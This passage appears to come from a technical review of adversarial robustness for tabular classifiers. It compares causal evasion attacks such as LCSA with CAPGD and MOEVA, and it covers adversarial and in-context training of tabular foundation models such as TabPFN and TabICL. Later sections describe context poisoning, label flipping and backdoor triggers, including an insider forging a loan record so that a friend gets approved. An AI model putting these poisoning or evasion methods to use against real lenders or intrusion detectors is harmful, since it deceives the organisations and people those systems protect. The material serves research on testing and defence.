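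LCSA applies the distance budget to the total change. In the second row of the table, a push of only 0.1 produces a total change of length 0.35. If the total is too large, LCSA clips or shrinks it after it has spread through the features, which can violate the equations again. For example, with a limit of 0.2 per feature, $x_3$ would stop at 1.2 instead of 1.25.

### The likelihood budget and the two stages

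A second budget limits how badly the altered record fits the learned models. Each numeric feature adds

$$\frac{(\tilde x_j - f_j(\tilde x_{\text{parents}}))^2}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

to the record's violation score, where $\sigma_j$ is the usual size of the feature's noise. A category adds more the less probable it is given its parents. LCSA averages the score over the ten models and lets it rise by at most $\gamma$.

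If the noise in the chain has a standard deviation of 0.1, increasing $x_2$ by 0.2 and letting the change spread to the features that depend on it adds 2 to the score, while changing $x_2$ alone adds 4.

In the main tests, $\gamma$ is the median score of the training records, which is a loose limit. With 28 numeric features and normally distributed noise, the median is about 14. If a single feature accounted for the whole score, an attack could move that feature about five standard deviations from its predicted value.

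If every equation is linear and the noise is normal, the score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the record and the average record. The correlation-shaped budgets described earlier use this distance to measure the change itself, while LCSA uses it to measure the record after the change, which is closer to what an anomaly detector does.

The search takes 20 steps in two stages:

1. For the first four steps, ignore the likelihood budget and adjust the pushes to increase the target model's loss.
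2. For the remaining 16, subtract a penalty whenever the record exceeds the likelihood budget. The penalty's weight grows for as long as the violation lasts.

During the search, a categorical feature can hold a mixture of categories, such as 70% employed and 30% retired. LCSA converts each mixture to its most probable category and keeps the record only if the model misclassifies it and it stays within the likelihood budget. Applying the likelihood budget from the first step weakened the attack, most noticeably on intensive-care data, where the networks' robust accuracy was 42.8% instead of 38.4%.

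### Best in 45 of 50 settings

Zhou and colleagues attacked the five network designs from TabularBench on its five datasets. The table shows the share of phishing addresses and defaulters that the networks still detected under attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. MOEVA is the evolutionary attack used on loans.

| Network | Phishing: CAPGD | Phishing: MOEVA | Phishing: LCSA | Loans: CAPGD | Loans: MOEVA | Loans: LCSA |
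|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 11.3% | 54.1% | 2.1% | 27.9% | 57.2% | 5.1% |
| RLN | 12.9% | 61.5% | 6.7% | 0.9% | 24.9% | 0.2% |
| VIME | 56.4% | 79.3% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 34.7% | 2.9% |
| STG | 73.1% | 84.7% | 14.8% | 56.4% | 63.8% | 46.3% |
| TabNet | 20.5% | 67.8% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 34.6% | 4.7% |

Across all datasets and two kinds of distance budget, robust accuracy was lowest under LCSA in 45 of 50 settings. Four of these were ties on botnet traffic, where no attack succeeded against the network.

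The comparison favours LCSA, because every attack had to meet the likelihood budget but only LCSA uses it in its search. The budget weakened MOEVA most. When Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA on loans without a likelihood budget, TabTransformer caught only 10.7% of defaulters, compared with 57.2% here. CAPGD's result barely changed, from 27.1% to 27.9%, so the budget does not explain LCSA's lead over CAPGD on that network.

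Zhou and colleagues left out CAA, which runs MOEVA wherever CAPGD fails, because they had tested the two attacks separately. But in the earlier loan tests, which had no likelihood budget, robust accuracy on three of the five networks was lower under CAA than it is under LCSA here.

CAA also had to satisfy written rules and could not change 19 features controlled by the lender. LCSA's published formulas include no mutability mask, so a change that spreads from one feature to another could alter a feature that the borrower cannot influence.

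Another test removed the ripple from LCSA and used PGD with the same treatment of categories. Average robust accuracy rose from 10.3% to 23.3% on phishing and from 11.7% to 31.5% on loans. This suggests that the learned structure helps the attack, but the simpler version also appears to drop the likelihood penalty, so the test does not isolate the ripple's effect.

LCSA's advantage over CAPGD is smaller under tight budgets. With both budgets at 0.1 on the phishing data, the networks still caught 62.1% of addresses under LCSA and 71.4% under CAPGD. The paper's text gives 25.4% for LCSA at this setting, but its figure shows that value for a distance budget of 0.3.

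### Checking records against known equations

On the artificial datasets, the structural consistency error can measure how well an attack preserves the true dependencies. It is the average gap between a feature and the value that its true equation gives. Changing $x_2$ alone in the chain leaves two gaps of 0.2, so the average over four features is 0.1.

| True structure | CAPGD: robust accuracy | CAPGD: error | LCSA: robust accuracy | LCSA: error |
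|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 8.3% | 1.59 | 13.9% | 0.14 |
| Two causes of one effect | 19.5% | 2.28 | 16.2% | 0.11 |
| One cause of two effects | 14.8% | 2.01 | 16.7% | 0.08 |
| Cycle | 18.7% | 2.15 | 15.3% | 0.64 |

LCSA's records are far more consistent. Its error is largest for the cycle, which a graph without cycles cannot represent.

CAPGD's large errors suggest that it ran without the equations, because with them its repair could have recalculated $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ after every step. The results therefore show that learning dependencies is useful when nobody has written them down, but they provide little evidence about how LCSA compares with exact repair.

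It is also unclear how LCSA learned the chain so well. The chain has four dependencies, but keeping the largest tenth of the weights would leave only two dependencies in each model. The ten models may have covered all four between them, or the researchers may have used another setting for these tests.

A more serious problem is that the robust accuracies can count correct answers as errors, because the label in these datasets is calculated from the features. In the chain, a record belongs to class 1 if $x_3+\log(x_2+1)\le 1$. Lowering $x_1$ from 0.3 to 0.2, with all its effects, reduces this sum from 1.22 to 0.84 and changes the correct label. The total change is well within the distance budget, so when a perfect classifier changes its answer too, the test counts that as a successful attack. Cai and colleagues exclude this kind of change.

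Zhou and colleagues checked the altered records from the real datasets against the written rules. LCSA's records broke at least one rule in 4.1% of cases for phishing, 22.6% for loans and 51.5% for botnets. A neural network can only approximate an exact formula such as the one for instalments. CAPGD's rates were higher, at 25.7%, 48.9% and 65.7%, but the researchers measured them before any step that makes a record valid, so they probably exclude the repair that CAPGD relies on.

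### Which way the arrows point

A table of observations often fits more than one causal graph, as with income and savings earlier. If two features are normally distributed and linearly related, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* that finding a unique graph requires further assumptions, for example about the form of the noise.

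The units of the features can also affect the learned graph. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (2022) describes an attack on an earlier method that, like LCSA, learns a graph by reducing prediction error while penalising cycles. The attack rescales the columns so that each feature varies more than the parents the attacker has chosen for it, which can make the method return the attacker's false graph. Zhou and colleagues scale features to between 0 and 1, so a column's original range could influence the direction of its arrows.

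If LCSA learns a causal arrow backwards, changes spread in the wrong direction. For example, if it learned that $x_2$ causes $x_1$, changing $x_1$ would leave $x_2$ at 0.8 when the true equation requires 1.0. The likelihood budget might not reveal the mistake, because it uses the same learned graph.

Zhou and colleagues reversed arrows in the graph to see how much their direction matters. On the data with one cause of two effects, robust accuracy stayed below 35% even as the structural error rose to 9.2, more than four times CAPGD's error. They present this as a strength, since the attack does not need a perfect graph. But it also means that a successful attack is not evidence that the graph is right. A tester who wants realistic records has to check the arrows another way, such as asking someone who knows how the features arise.

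### Anomaly detectors and boosted trees

A bank could run an anomaly detector alongside its model and send unusual records for review. Zhou and colleagues trained an isolation forest on unaltered records and counted how many successful attacks it flagged.

| Attack | Phishing | Loans | Intensive care | Botnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD | 61.4% | 49.6% | 78.5% | 85.6% |
| MOEVA | 38.3% | 26.5% | 60.6% | 70.2% |
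| CaFA | 32.7% | 21.3% | 63.2% | 73.7% |
| LCSA | 19.4% | 10.3% | 33.7% | 52.9% |

LCSA is the hardest attack to detect on every dataset, including malware, where the detector flagged 23.2% of LCSA's records. Keeping related features consistent evidently makes an attack harder to detect. However, Zhou and colleagues do not report how many genuine records the detector flagged, so the table doesn't show whether the detector would be practical for a bank. They also used only one detector for each dataset, and Itzhakev and colleagues' approach of comparing a record with the class it imitates might catch more of LCSA's records.

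LCSA needs gradients, so it cannot attack boosted trees directly. Zhou and colleagues therefore used TabNet to create altered phishing records and tested them on two tree models. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 32.4%, and LightGBM's fell from 98.2% to 35.1%. Records altered by CAPGD reduced accuracy only to 51.2% and 64.5%, respectively. The researchers suggest that trees classify records by combinations of features, so changing related features together is more likely to cross several thresholds at once.

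MOEVA came closest to LCSA, leaving XGBoost at 37.1% and LightGBM at 49.6%. This is odd because, under the same budgets, it had left TabNet at 67.8%. MOEVA needs no gradients, so it may have searched against the trees directly. If so, LCSA did better with less access to the target.

### Training against causal changes

Zhou and colleagues also trained all the networks on records altered by LCSA. The table shows the share of phishing addresses that TabTransformer caught before and after this training.

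| Attack | Ordinary training | Training against LCSA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| PGD | 34.7% | 89.3% |
| CAPGD | 11.3% | 86.7% |
| CaFA | 17.2% | 85.4% |
| MOEVA | 54.1% | 84.2% |
| LCSA | 2.1% | 88.9% |

The gains are large and extend to attacks that the network did not train on, but the score on unaltered addresses falls by about two points. On loans, TabTransformer's score under LCSA rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, while its score on unaltered loans fell from 69.5% to 67.2%.

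Training also changed which attack is strongest. LCSA was by far the most damaging attack on the ordinary network, but MOEVA and CaFA both do more damage to the trained one. LCSA is not the strongest attack on any of the 25 trained networks. The 88.9% therefore overstates TabTransformer's robustness, which is at most 84.2%, and choosing the best attack for each address would probably lower it further. The network may have learned to resist LCSA's changes, or training may have made its gradients less useful for attacks, which would not affect MOEVA.

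The clean scores before training match the recall that other studies report for these networks, so these figures probably cover only the class the networks are meant to detect. The clean scores rule out a network that flags everything or nothing, but Zhou and colleagues do not report false alarms after training, so the trained network could still block more legitimate sites than before.

They also don't compare their training with ordinary adversarial training. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, a PGD-trained TabTransformer caught 52.9% of phishing addresses under CAA, far below 84.2%. But CAA was a harder test because it combines two attacks and had no likelihood budget. Running CAA on the LCSA-trained network would give a fair comparison.

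Ehyaei and colleagues compared causal training with ordinary training on simulated loans. They generated the loans from known equations, so the causal graph is known to be correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Records that a small causal change can flip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 23% |
| Standard adversarial | 81% | 16% |
| Causal adversarial | 67% | 19% |
| Causal, with a smoother objective | 70% | 14% |

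Causal adversarial training produced less accurate and less robust models than standard adversarial training. Part of the reason may be that it also had to meet a fairness requirement that the decision should not change when a sensitive attribute changes along with the features it affects. Ehyaei and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to known difficulties with adversarial training. With their smoother objective, which penalises sharp changes in the model's output instead of searching for an attack, the share of records that could be flipped fell to 14%, but accuracy still dropped by 15 points. A similar objective that ignored the causal graph reduced that share to 12%, with an accuracy of 69%.

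## Tabular foundation models: changing the examples instead of the weights

The networks and trees described so far each learned from one table, and adversarial training changed what they learned. A tabular foundation model needs no training on the table it makes predictions for. Given a set of labelled records, called the context, it predicts the label of a new record in a single pass. A lender could supply 10,000 past loans and one application and get back a probability of default. The defender can therefore change the past loans instead of the model's weights.

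### How the models predict

Two of the best-known models, TabPFN and TabICL, are transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models. Their developers train them in advance on a large number of synthetic tables, many generated from random structural causal models. In each table, the network receives some labeled records and has to predict the labels of others, so it learns a general procedure for predicting from examples. Its weights can then stay fixed for every new table.

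Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined that procedure on 49 datasets. They found that the second version of TabPFN, TabPFNv2, behaves much like a weighted vote among the context records:

$$P(c\mid x)\approx\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n(x)\,\mathbf{1}[y_n=c]$$

Here $\alpha_n(x)$ is the weight of context record $n$ in the prediction for the new record $x$, and the weights add up to 1. If past defaulters account for 0.7 of the weight, the predicted probability of default is about 70%. This vote had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own probabilities. Forcing all the weights to be equal reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49.

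TabICLv2 instead seems to average its internal representations of each class and choose the class whose average is nearest to the new record. That rule alone was 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the full model. Later versions of TabPFN compute the vote explicitly. For example, the model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) has a final layer that does this.

### Attacks on the new record

Djilani and colleagues attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL with CAPGD and CAA, altering the new records but not the context. They measured recall, as in their tests of conventional networks. Without a defence, TabPFNv2 identified 9.0% of defaulters under CAA, and TabICL identified 10.2%.

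They conclude that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones, but the two foundation models rank in the middle of their results. On loans, four of the five conventional networks did worse than TabPFNv2, and XGBoost caught 10.3%. On phishing, TabPFNv2 caught 25.2% of addresses, compared with 16.3% for XGBoost and about 10% for three of the networks.

An attacker can fool a tabular foundation model without access to it. Djilani and colleagues altered loan records to fool a VIME network. On those records, TabPFNv2 detected 9.9% of defaulters and TabICL detected 8.8%. On phishing data, records altered to fool an RLN network reduced TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%, while running the CAA attack directly on TabICL reduced it only to 20.3%. CAA therefore fails to find some alterations that fool TabICL.

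Foundation models are also convenient stand-ins for the model an attacker wants to fool, because the attacker only has to supply some records. On intensive care data, adversarial records made against TabICL cut XGBoost's detection rate from 80.4% to 56.7%, a larger drop than records made against any other stand-in caused.

Keeping the context secret helps in some cases. When the attacker ran TabPFNv2 with the target's exact context, the target caught 9.2% of defaulters. It caught 32.6% when the attacker used different loans from the same source, and 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of the target's context. In intensive care, the three figures were much closer, at 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%. Secrecy would not have stopped the VIME attack on loans, which did not use a foundation model's context.

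### Two objectives

Djilani and colleagues adapt the min-max objective in two ways. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ and keeps the context $C$ as it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(h(x+\delta\mid C,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial in-context learning keeps the weights and changes the context records by $\delta^*$, without changing their labels:

$$\min_{\delta^*}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(h(x+\delta\mid C+\delta^*,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

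In both, $h$ is the model's prediction, and the attacker alters the new record by $\delta$. For fine-tuning, the researchers divide the training records into parts. They attack each part in turn, using the others as context, and update the weights to correct the resulting errors.

In-context training uses the same rotation but stores the attacked records:

1. Start with the ordinary training records as the context. Keep a clean copy, and mark which records the attack may alter.
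2. Shuffle the context and the clean copy in the same way, and divide each into five parts.
3. Take the first part. With the other four parts of the current context as examples, attack the clean versions of the marked records, using a budget of 0.3.
4. Put the attacked records into the context in place of their earlier versions, with their correct labels.
5. Do the same for the other four parts. The examples now include records attacked in earlier steps, so each new attack faces a context that has already changed.
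6. Repeat from step 2 for up to 20 rounds, then use the final context for predictions.

Each attack starts from the clean record so that every altered record stays within 0.3 of a real one. If the changes accumulated, twenty attacks of up to 0.3 each could move a record by as much as 6, and a loan labelled as a default could end up with the details of a very safe borrower.

The second objective is to change the context so that new records are harder to attack. The procedure pursues this indirectly, by inserting changes that caused the model to mispredict the context records themselves, on the assumption that they will help with new records too.

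### What in-context training achieves

The table shows the share of defaulters, phishing addresses and patient deaths that each model identified under CAA with a test budget of 0.5.

| Model and defence | Attack used in training | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, none | – | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, fine-tuning | CAPGD | 12.8% | 31.8% | 25.7% |
| TabPFNv2, fine-tuning | CAA | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
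| TabPFNv2, in-context | CAPGD | 14.7% | 25.9% | 42.5% |
| TabPFNv2, in-context | CAA | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, none | – | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL, fine-tuning | CAPGD | 4.3% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| TabICL, fine-tuning | CAA | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL, in-context | CAPGD | 20.8% | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| TabICL, in-context | CAA | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

In-context training with CAA gave the best result for both models on all three datasets. On a fourth dataset, of homeowners' credit histories, it raised TabPFNv2's score from 0.3% to 35.4% and TabICL's from 10.9% to 40.8%. The best adversarially trained conventional network scored 24.5% on that dataset, excluding a TabNet that made the same prediction for everyone.

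In-context training with CAA raised false-alarm rates by at most about two percentage points on the three main datasets, so these gains did not come from flagging everyone. TabPFNv2's rate, calculated from its recall and accuracy, rose from about 30% to 31% on loans and from 4% to 6% on phishing, and stayed at 13% in intensive care. TabICL's largest increase was from 16% to 18%, in intensive care. AUC on ordinary data fell by at most 0.004.

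On phishing, this makes TabICL the most useful of the defended models. It caught 75.6% of addresses under attack while blocking about 6% of legitimate sites, whereas the conventional networks that caught more blocked at least 22%. On loans, RLN is still well ahead at 63.0%, although it also flags more good borrowers.

However, the comparison with conventional networks is uneven. Those networks were trained against plain PGD, while the successful contexts were generated with CAA, the attack also used in the test. Training the conventional networks against CAA might have helped them too.

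### Why the weaker attack fails

Testing a model with the same attack used in training can greatly overstate its robustness. After in-context training with CAPGD, TabPFNv2 caught 94.7% of phishing addresses under CAPGD, almost as many as with no attack. Under CAA it caught 25.9%, about the same as with the original context. The new context had made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, but MOEVA, the gradient-free half of CAA, found nearly as many successful changes as before.

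In-context training did not beat fine-tuning when both defences used CAPGD and TabPFNv2 was tested on phishing addresses under CAA, although Djilani and colleagues write that it did so in all cases. The fine-tuned model caught 31.8% of the phishing addresses.

The results for contexts built with CAA may be too high for a related reason. TabPFNv2 with such a context caught 96.1% of phishing addresses under CAPGD and 69.4% under CAA, so the measured robustness depends almost entirely on how well MOEVA searches. On the undefended models, extending that search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved the phishing score, so running it beyond the standard 100 would probably lower the 69.4%. Records transferred from another network are also a threat, since they were more effective than CAA against the undefended TabICL.

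### Does the context matter more than the weights?

Djilani and colleagues suggest that in-context training works better because a foundation model relies more on its context than on its weights on a new task. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, gives evidence that the context can strongly influence predictions. On 30 datasets, Alparslan replaced one context record with an exact copy of the record to be classified. When the copy had the correct label, it corrected 79% of TabICLv2's mistakes and 84% of TabPFN-3.5's.

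A vote among context records would explain how an attacked record can help. For example, when classifying a disguised defaulter, the model might give 0.7 of the weight to good borrowers and 0.3 to defaulters, and so predict repayment. In-context training might already have added a similarly disguised loan to the context, labelled as a default. If that loan takes half of the weight and the other weights shrink by half, defaulters hold 0.65 and the model predicts a default. A single record can also increase the weight on other records of its class. When Alparslan inserted a copy with the wrong label into TabPFN-3.5's context and the prediction changed, the copy held 31% of the weight on average, and the weight on genuine records with that label rose from 11% to 45%.

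In TabICLv2, one record among thousands barely moves a class average. The copy instead moved the model's representation of the new record towards the average of the copy's class.

These experiments show that a context record can strongly affect a prediction, but the effect was very local. Inserting a copy changed the average AUC on other records by at most 0.001. A hardened context can help only if new attacks are near the records it contains, and an attacker who knows the context can look for attacks far from those records.

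The comparison with fine-tuning is also weak evidence that the weights cannot be made robust, because Djilani and colleagues used a short run at one very low learning rate, 0.000001. If fine-tuning ran for 20 rounds of five updates, it made 100 updates in total. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, which means few weights would have moved by more than about 0.0001. Changes this small can still matter, since fine-tuning with CAPGD cut TabICL's recall on unaltered intensive-care records from 75.5% to 54.6%.

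Conventional models can also depend on individual records. Alparslan trained several on tables that contained one wrongly labelled copy. The copy reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions and 52% of those of CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, but only 1.8% of a logistic regression's. In-context training might therefore work because it produces good training data. Training a random forest on the hardened context and then attacking it would test this directly. If the forest became as robust as the foundation model, the robustness would come from the records rather than from how foundation models use them.

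### What the convergence theorem covers

Djilani and colleagues prove that in-context training settles down, meaning that the context eventually stops changing and reaches a point where small adjustments no longer reduce the loss. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The changes to the context stay within a bounded range.
- The held-out records used to measure progress follow the same distribution as future ones.
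- The worst-case loss changes smoothly as the context changes.
- Each replacement lowers the expected worst-case loss on held-out records by an amount that depends on the size of the change.
- The steps shrink over time at a suitable rate.

The fourth assumption takes for granted most of what a defender would want proved. Djilani and colleagues suggest enforcing it by checking the held-out loss after every replacement, but the published algorithm has no such check. The phishing result for CAPGD is a reason for caution, because up to 20 rounds of replacements left robust accuracy under CAA almost unchanged.

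The smoothness assumption is also doubtful, because the researchers found TabPFNv2 numerically unstable at times. The proof describes small, shrinking steps from the current version of one record, but the algorithm attacks a fifth of the context at a time and starts from the clean versions. Even if the assumptions held, the context could stop changing without being robust.

### Attacks on the context

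In-context training assumes that the defender controls the context, but a company may connect the model to a live table that many employees and programs can edit. Alparslan's main experiment concerns an attacker with access to such a table. For example, someone at a lender could enter a false past loan with exactly the same details as a friend's application, mark it as repaid, and delete it once the friend has been approved.

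One wrongly labelled copy reversed 53% of TabICLv2's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Because performance on other records hardly changed, routine monitoring would miss the attack. A simple check for duplicates found every copy and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary records, but an attacker could avoid it by changing a digit. The experiments cover only numerical features, contexts of at most 2,400 records, and datasets on which both models did well.

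Random errors do much less harm. According to *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), TabPFN stayed accurate on synthetic data as the share of mislabelled records grew. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared several kinds of interference on two sets of network traffic. They gave TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL 2,000 labelled records, half of them malicious, and tested each attack on 1,000 others, repeating everything five times:

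- Label flipping marks malicious context records as benign. With a poison level of 20%, accuracy on the first dataset was still 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 but fell to 88.2% for TabICL.
- A backdoor sets a few features of some context records to an extreme value and labels those records benign. With only 10 such records, 95.9% of malicious traffic with the same extreme values got past TabPFN-2.5, and 99.7% got past TabICL. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed high.
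- Biased selection fills up to 20% of the context with genuine, correctly labelled records that lie close to the other class. It had no consistent effect.
- Evasion alters the new record, as in the rest of the adversarial-training literature.

The evasion attack used a small neural network trained to imitate each target. Nassiri and colleagues compared the attack with random changes of the same size to see whether it did more than add noise. The table shows the largest difference between the two success rates, in percentage points.

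| Dataset | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, mixed attacks | 38.0 | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| N-BaIoT, botnets | 54.3 | 51.4 | 52.0 |

Foundation models and boosted trees were about equally vulnerable to the attack. On the first dataset, the difference between the attack's effect on TabICL and that of random noise shrank to 0.6 points at the largest budget, because noise alone fooled the model almost as often as the attack did. The attack could change every feature separately and did not check whether the altered records described possible traffic, so these figures do not measure what a real intruder could do.

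The backdoor never worked on XGBoost, but Nassiri and colleagues had trained XGBoost on clean records. Alparslan's results for conventional models suggest that XGBoost would be less safe if trained on poisoned records. All three models were almost perfectly accurate before any attack, so harder tasks could give different results. The main backdoor used values ten standard deviations from the average, which a range check would easily spot.

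Biloš and colleagues designed attacks around the two prediction methods they had identified, and tested them on 24 datasets. One attack flips the labels of the context records that are closest on average to all the others, which should disrupt prediction by voting. It lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy by 3.7 points and TabICLv2's by 3.3. Another replaces each value with its rank in its column, which keeps the order but destroys the distances that class averages depend on. It lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy by 8.0 points and TabICLv2's by 10.1. Because each attack reduced both models' accuracy by similar amounts, these results do little to confirm that the methods differ. The experiment with equal weights is better evidence.

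A third model, Mitra, lost only 0.4 points when ranks replaced the values, because it converts features to quantiles first. Biloš and colleagues propose two defences, similar conversions and giving less weight to context records that influence many predictions, but they leave testing them to later work. Their study excludes very large tables and does not vary the synthetic data used to train the models.

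### Larger contexts and newer training methods

TabPFNv2 handles at most 10,000 context records and 500 features. Djilani and colleagues therefore had to choose a small sample from about 915,000 training loans and leave out the botnet and malware datasets. They also could not run TabICL with more than 10,000 records, although its developers designed it for 500,000. The conventional networks in their comparison had no such limit.

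The model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September, has since raised these limits to a million records and 6,000 features, enough for the loans and the 756 botnet features. It ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark of accuracy on tables. Accuracy on such benchmarks is weak evidence of how well a model handles altered records, and Alparslan's results show that this version still follows a forged label.

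In-context training will take much longer with larger contexts. With CAPGD, the faster of the two attacks, it took about two hours for TabPFNv2 on loans and more than five and a half hours on intensive care. A million records would require a hundred times as many attacks, each against a context a hundred times as long. A defender could alter only some of the records, but a few thousand altered loans might have little influence among a million ordinary ones.

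If the weights were changed before release, one training run would serve every user. In *RAD-TFM*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026) continue training TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 with an adversary that chooses which kinds of synthetic table to generate. The adversary favours tables on which the model does worse than boosted trees or a random forest. Training on fewer than 100,000 extra tables improved TabPFNv2 on six groups of benchmarks. The adversary makes whole tables harder to learn from but does not alter individual records to fool the model, so the method addresses unfamiliar data, not evasion. The same training loop could in principle include attacked records. Because the synthetic tables come from known causal models, the effect of each change on the dependent features could be calculated exactly.
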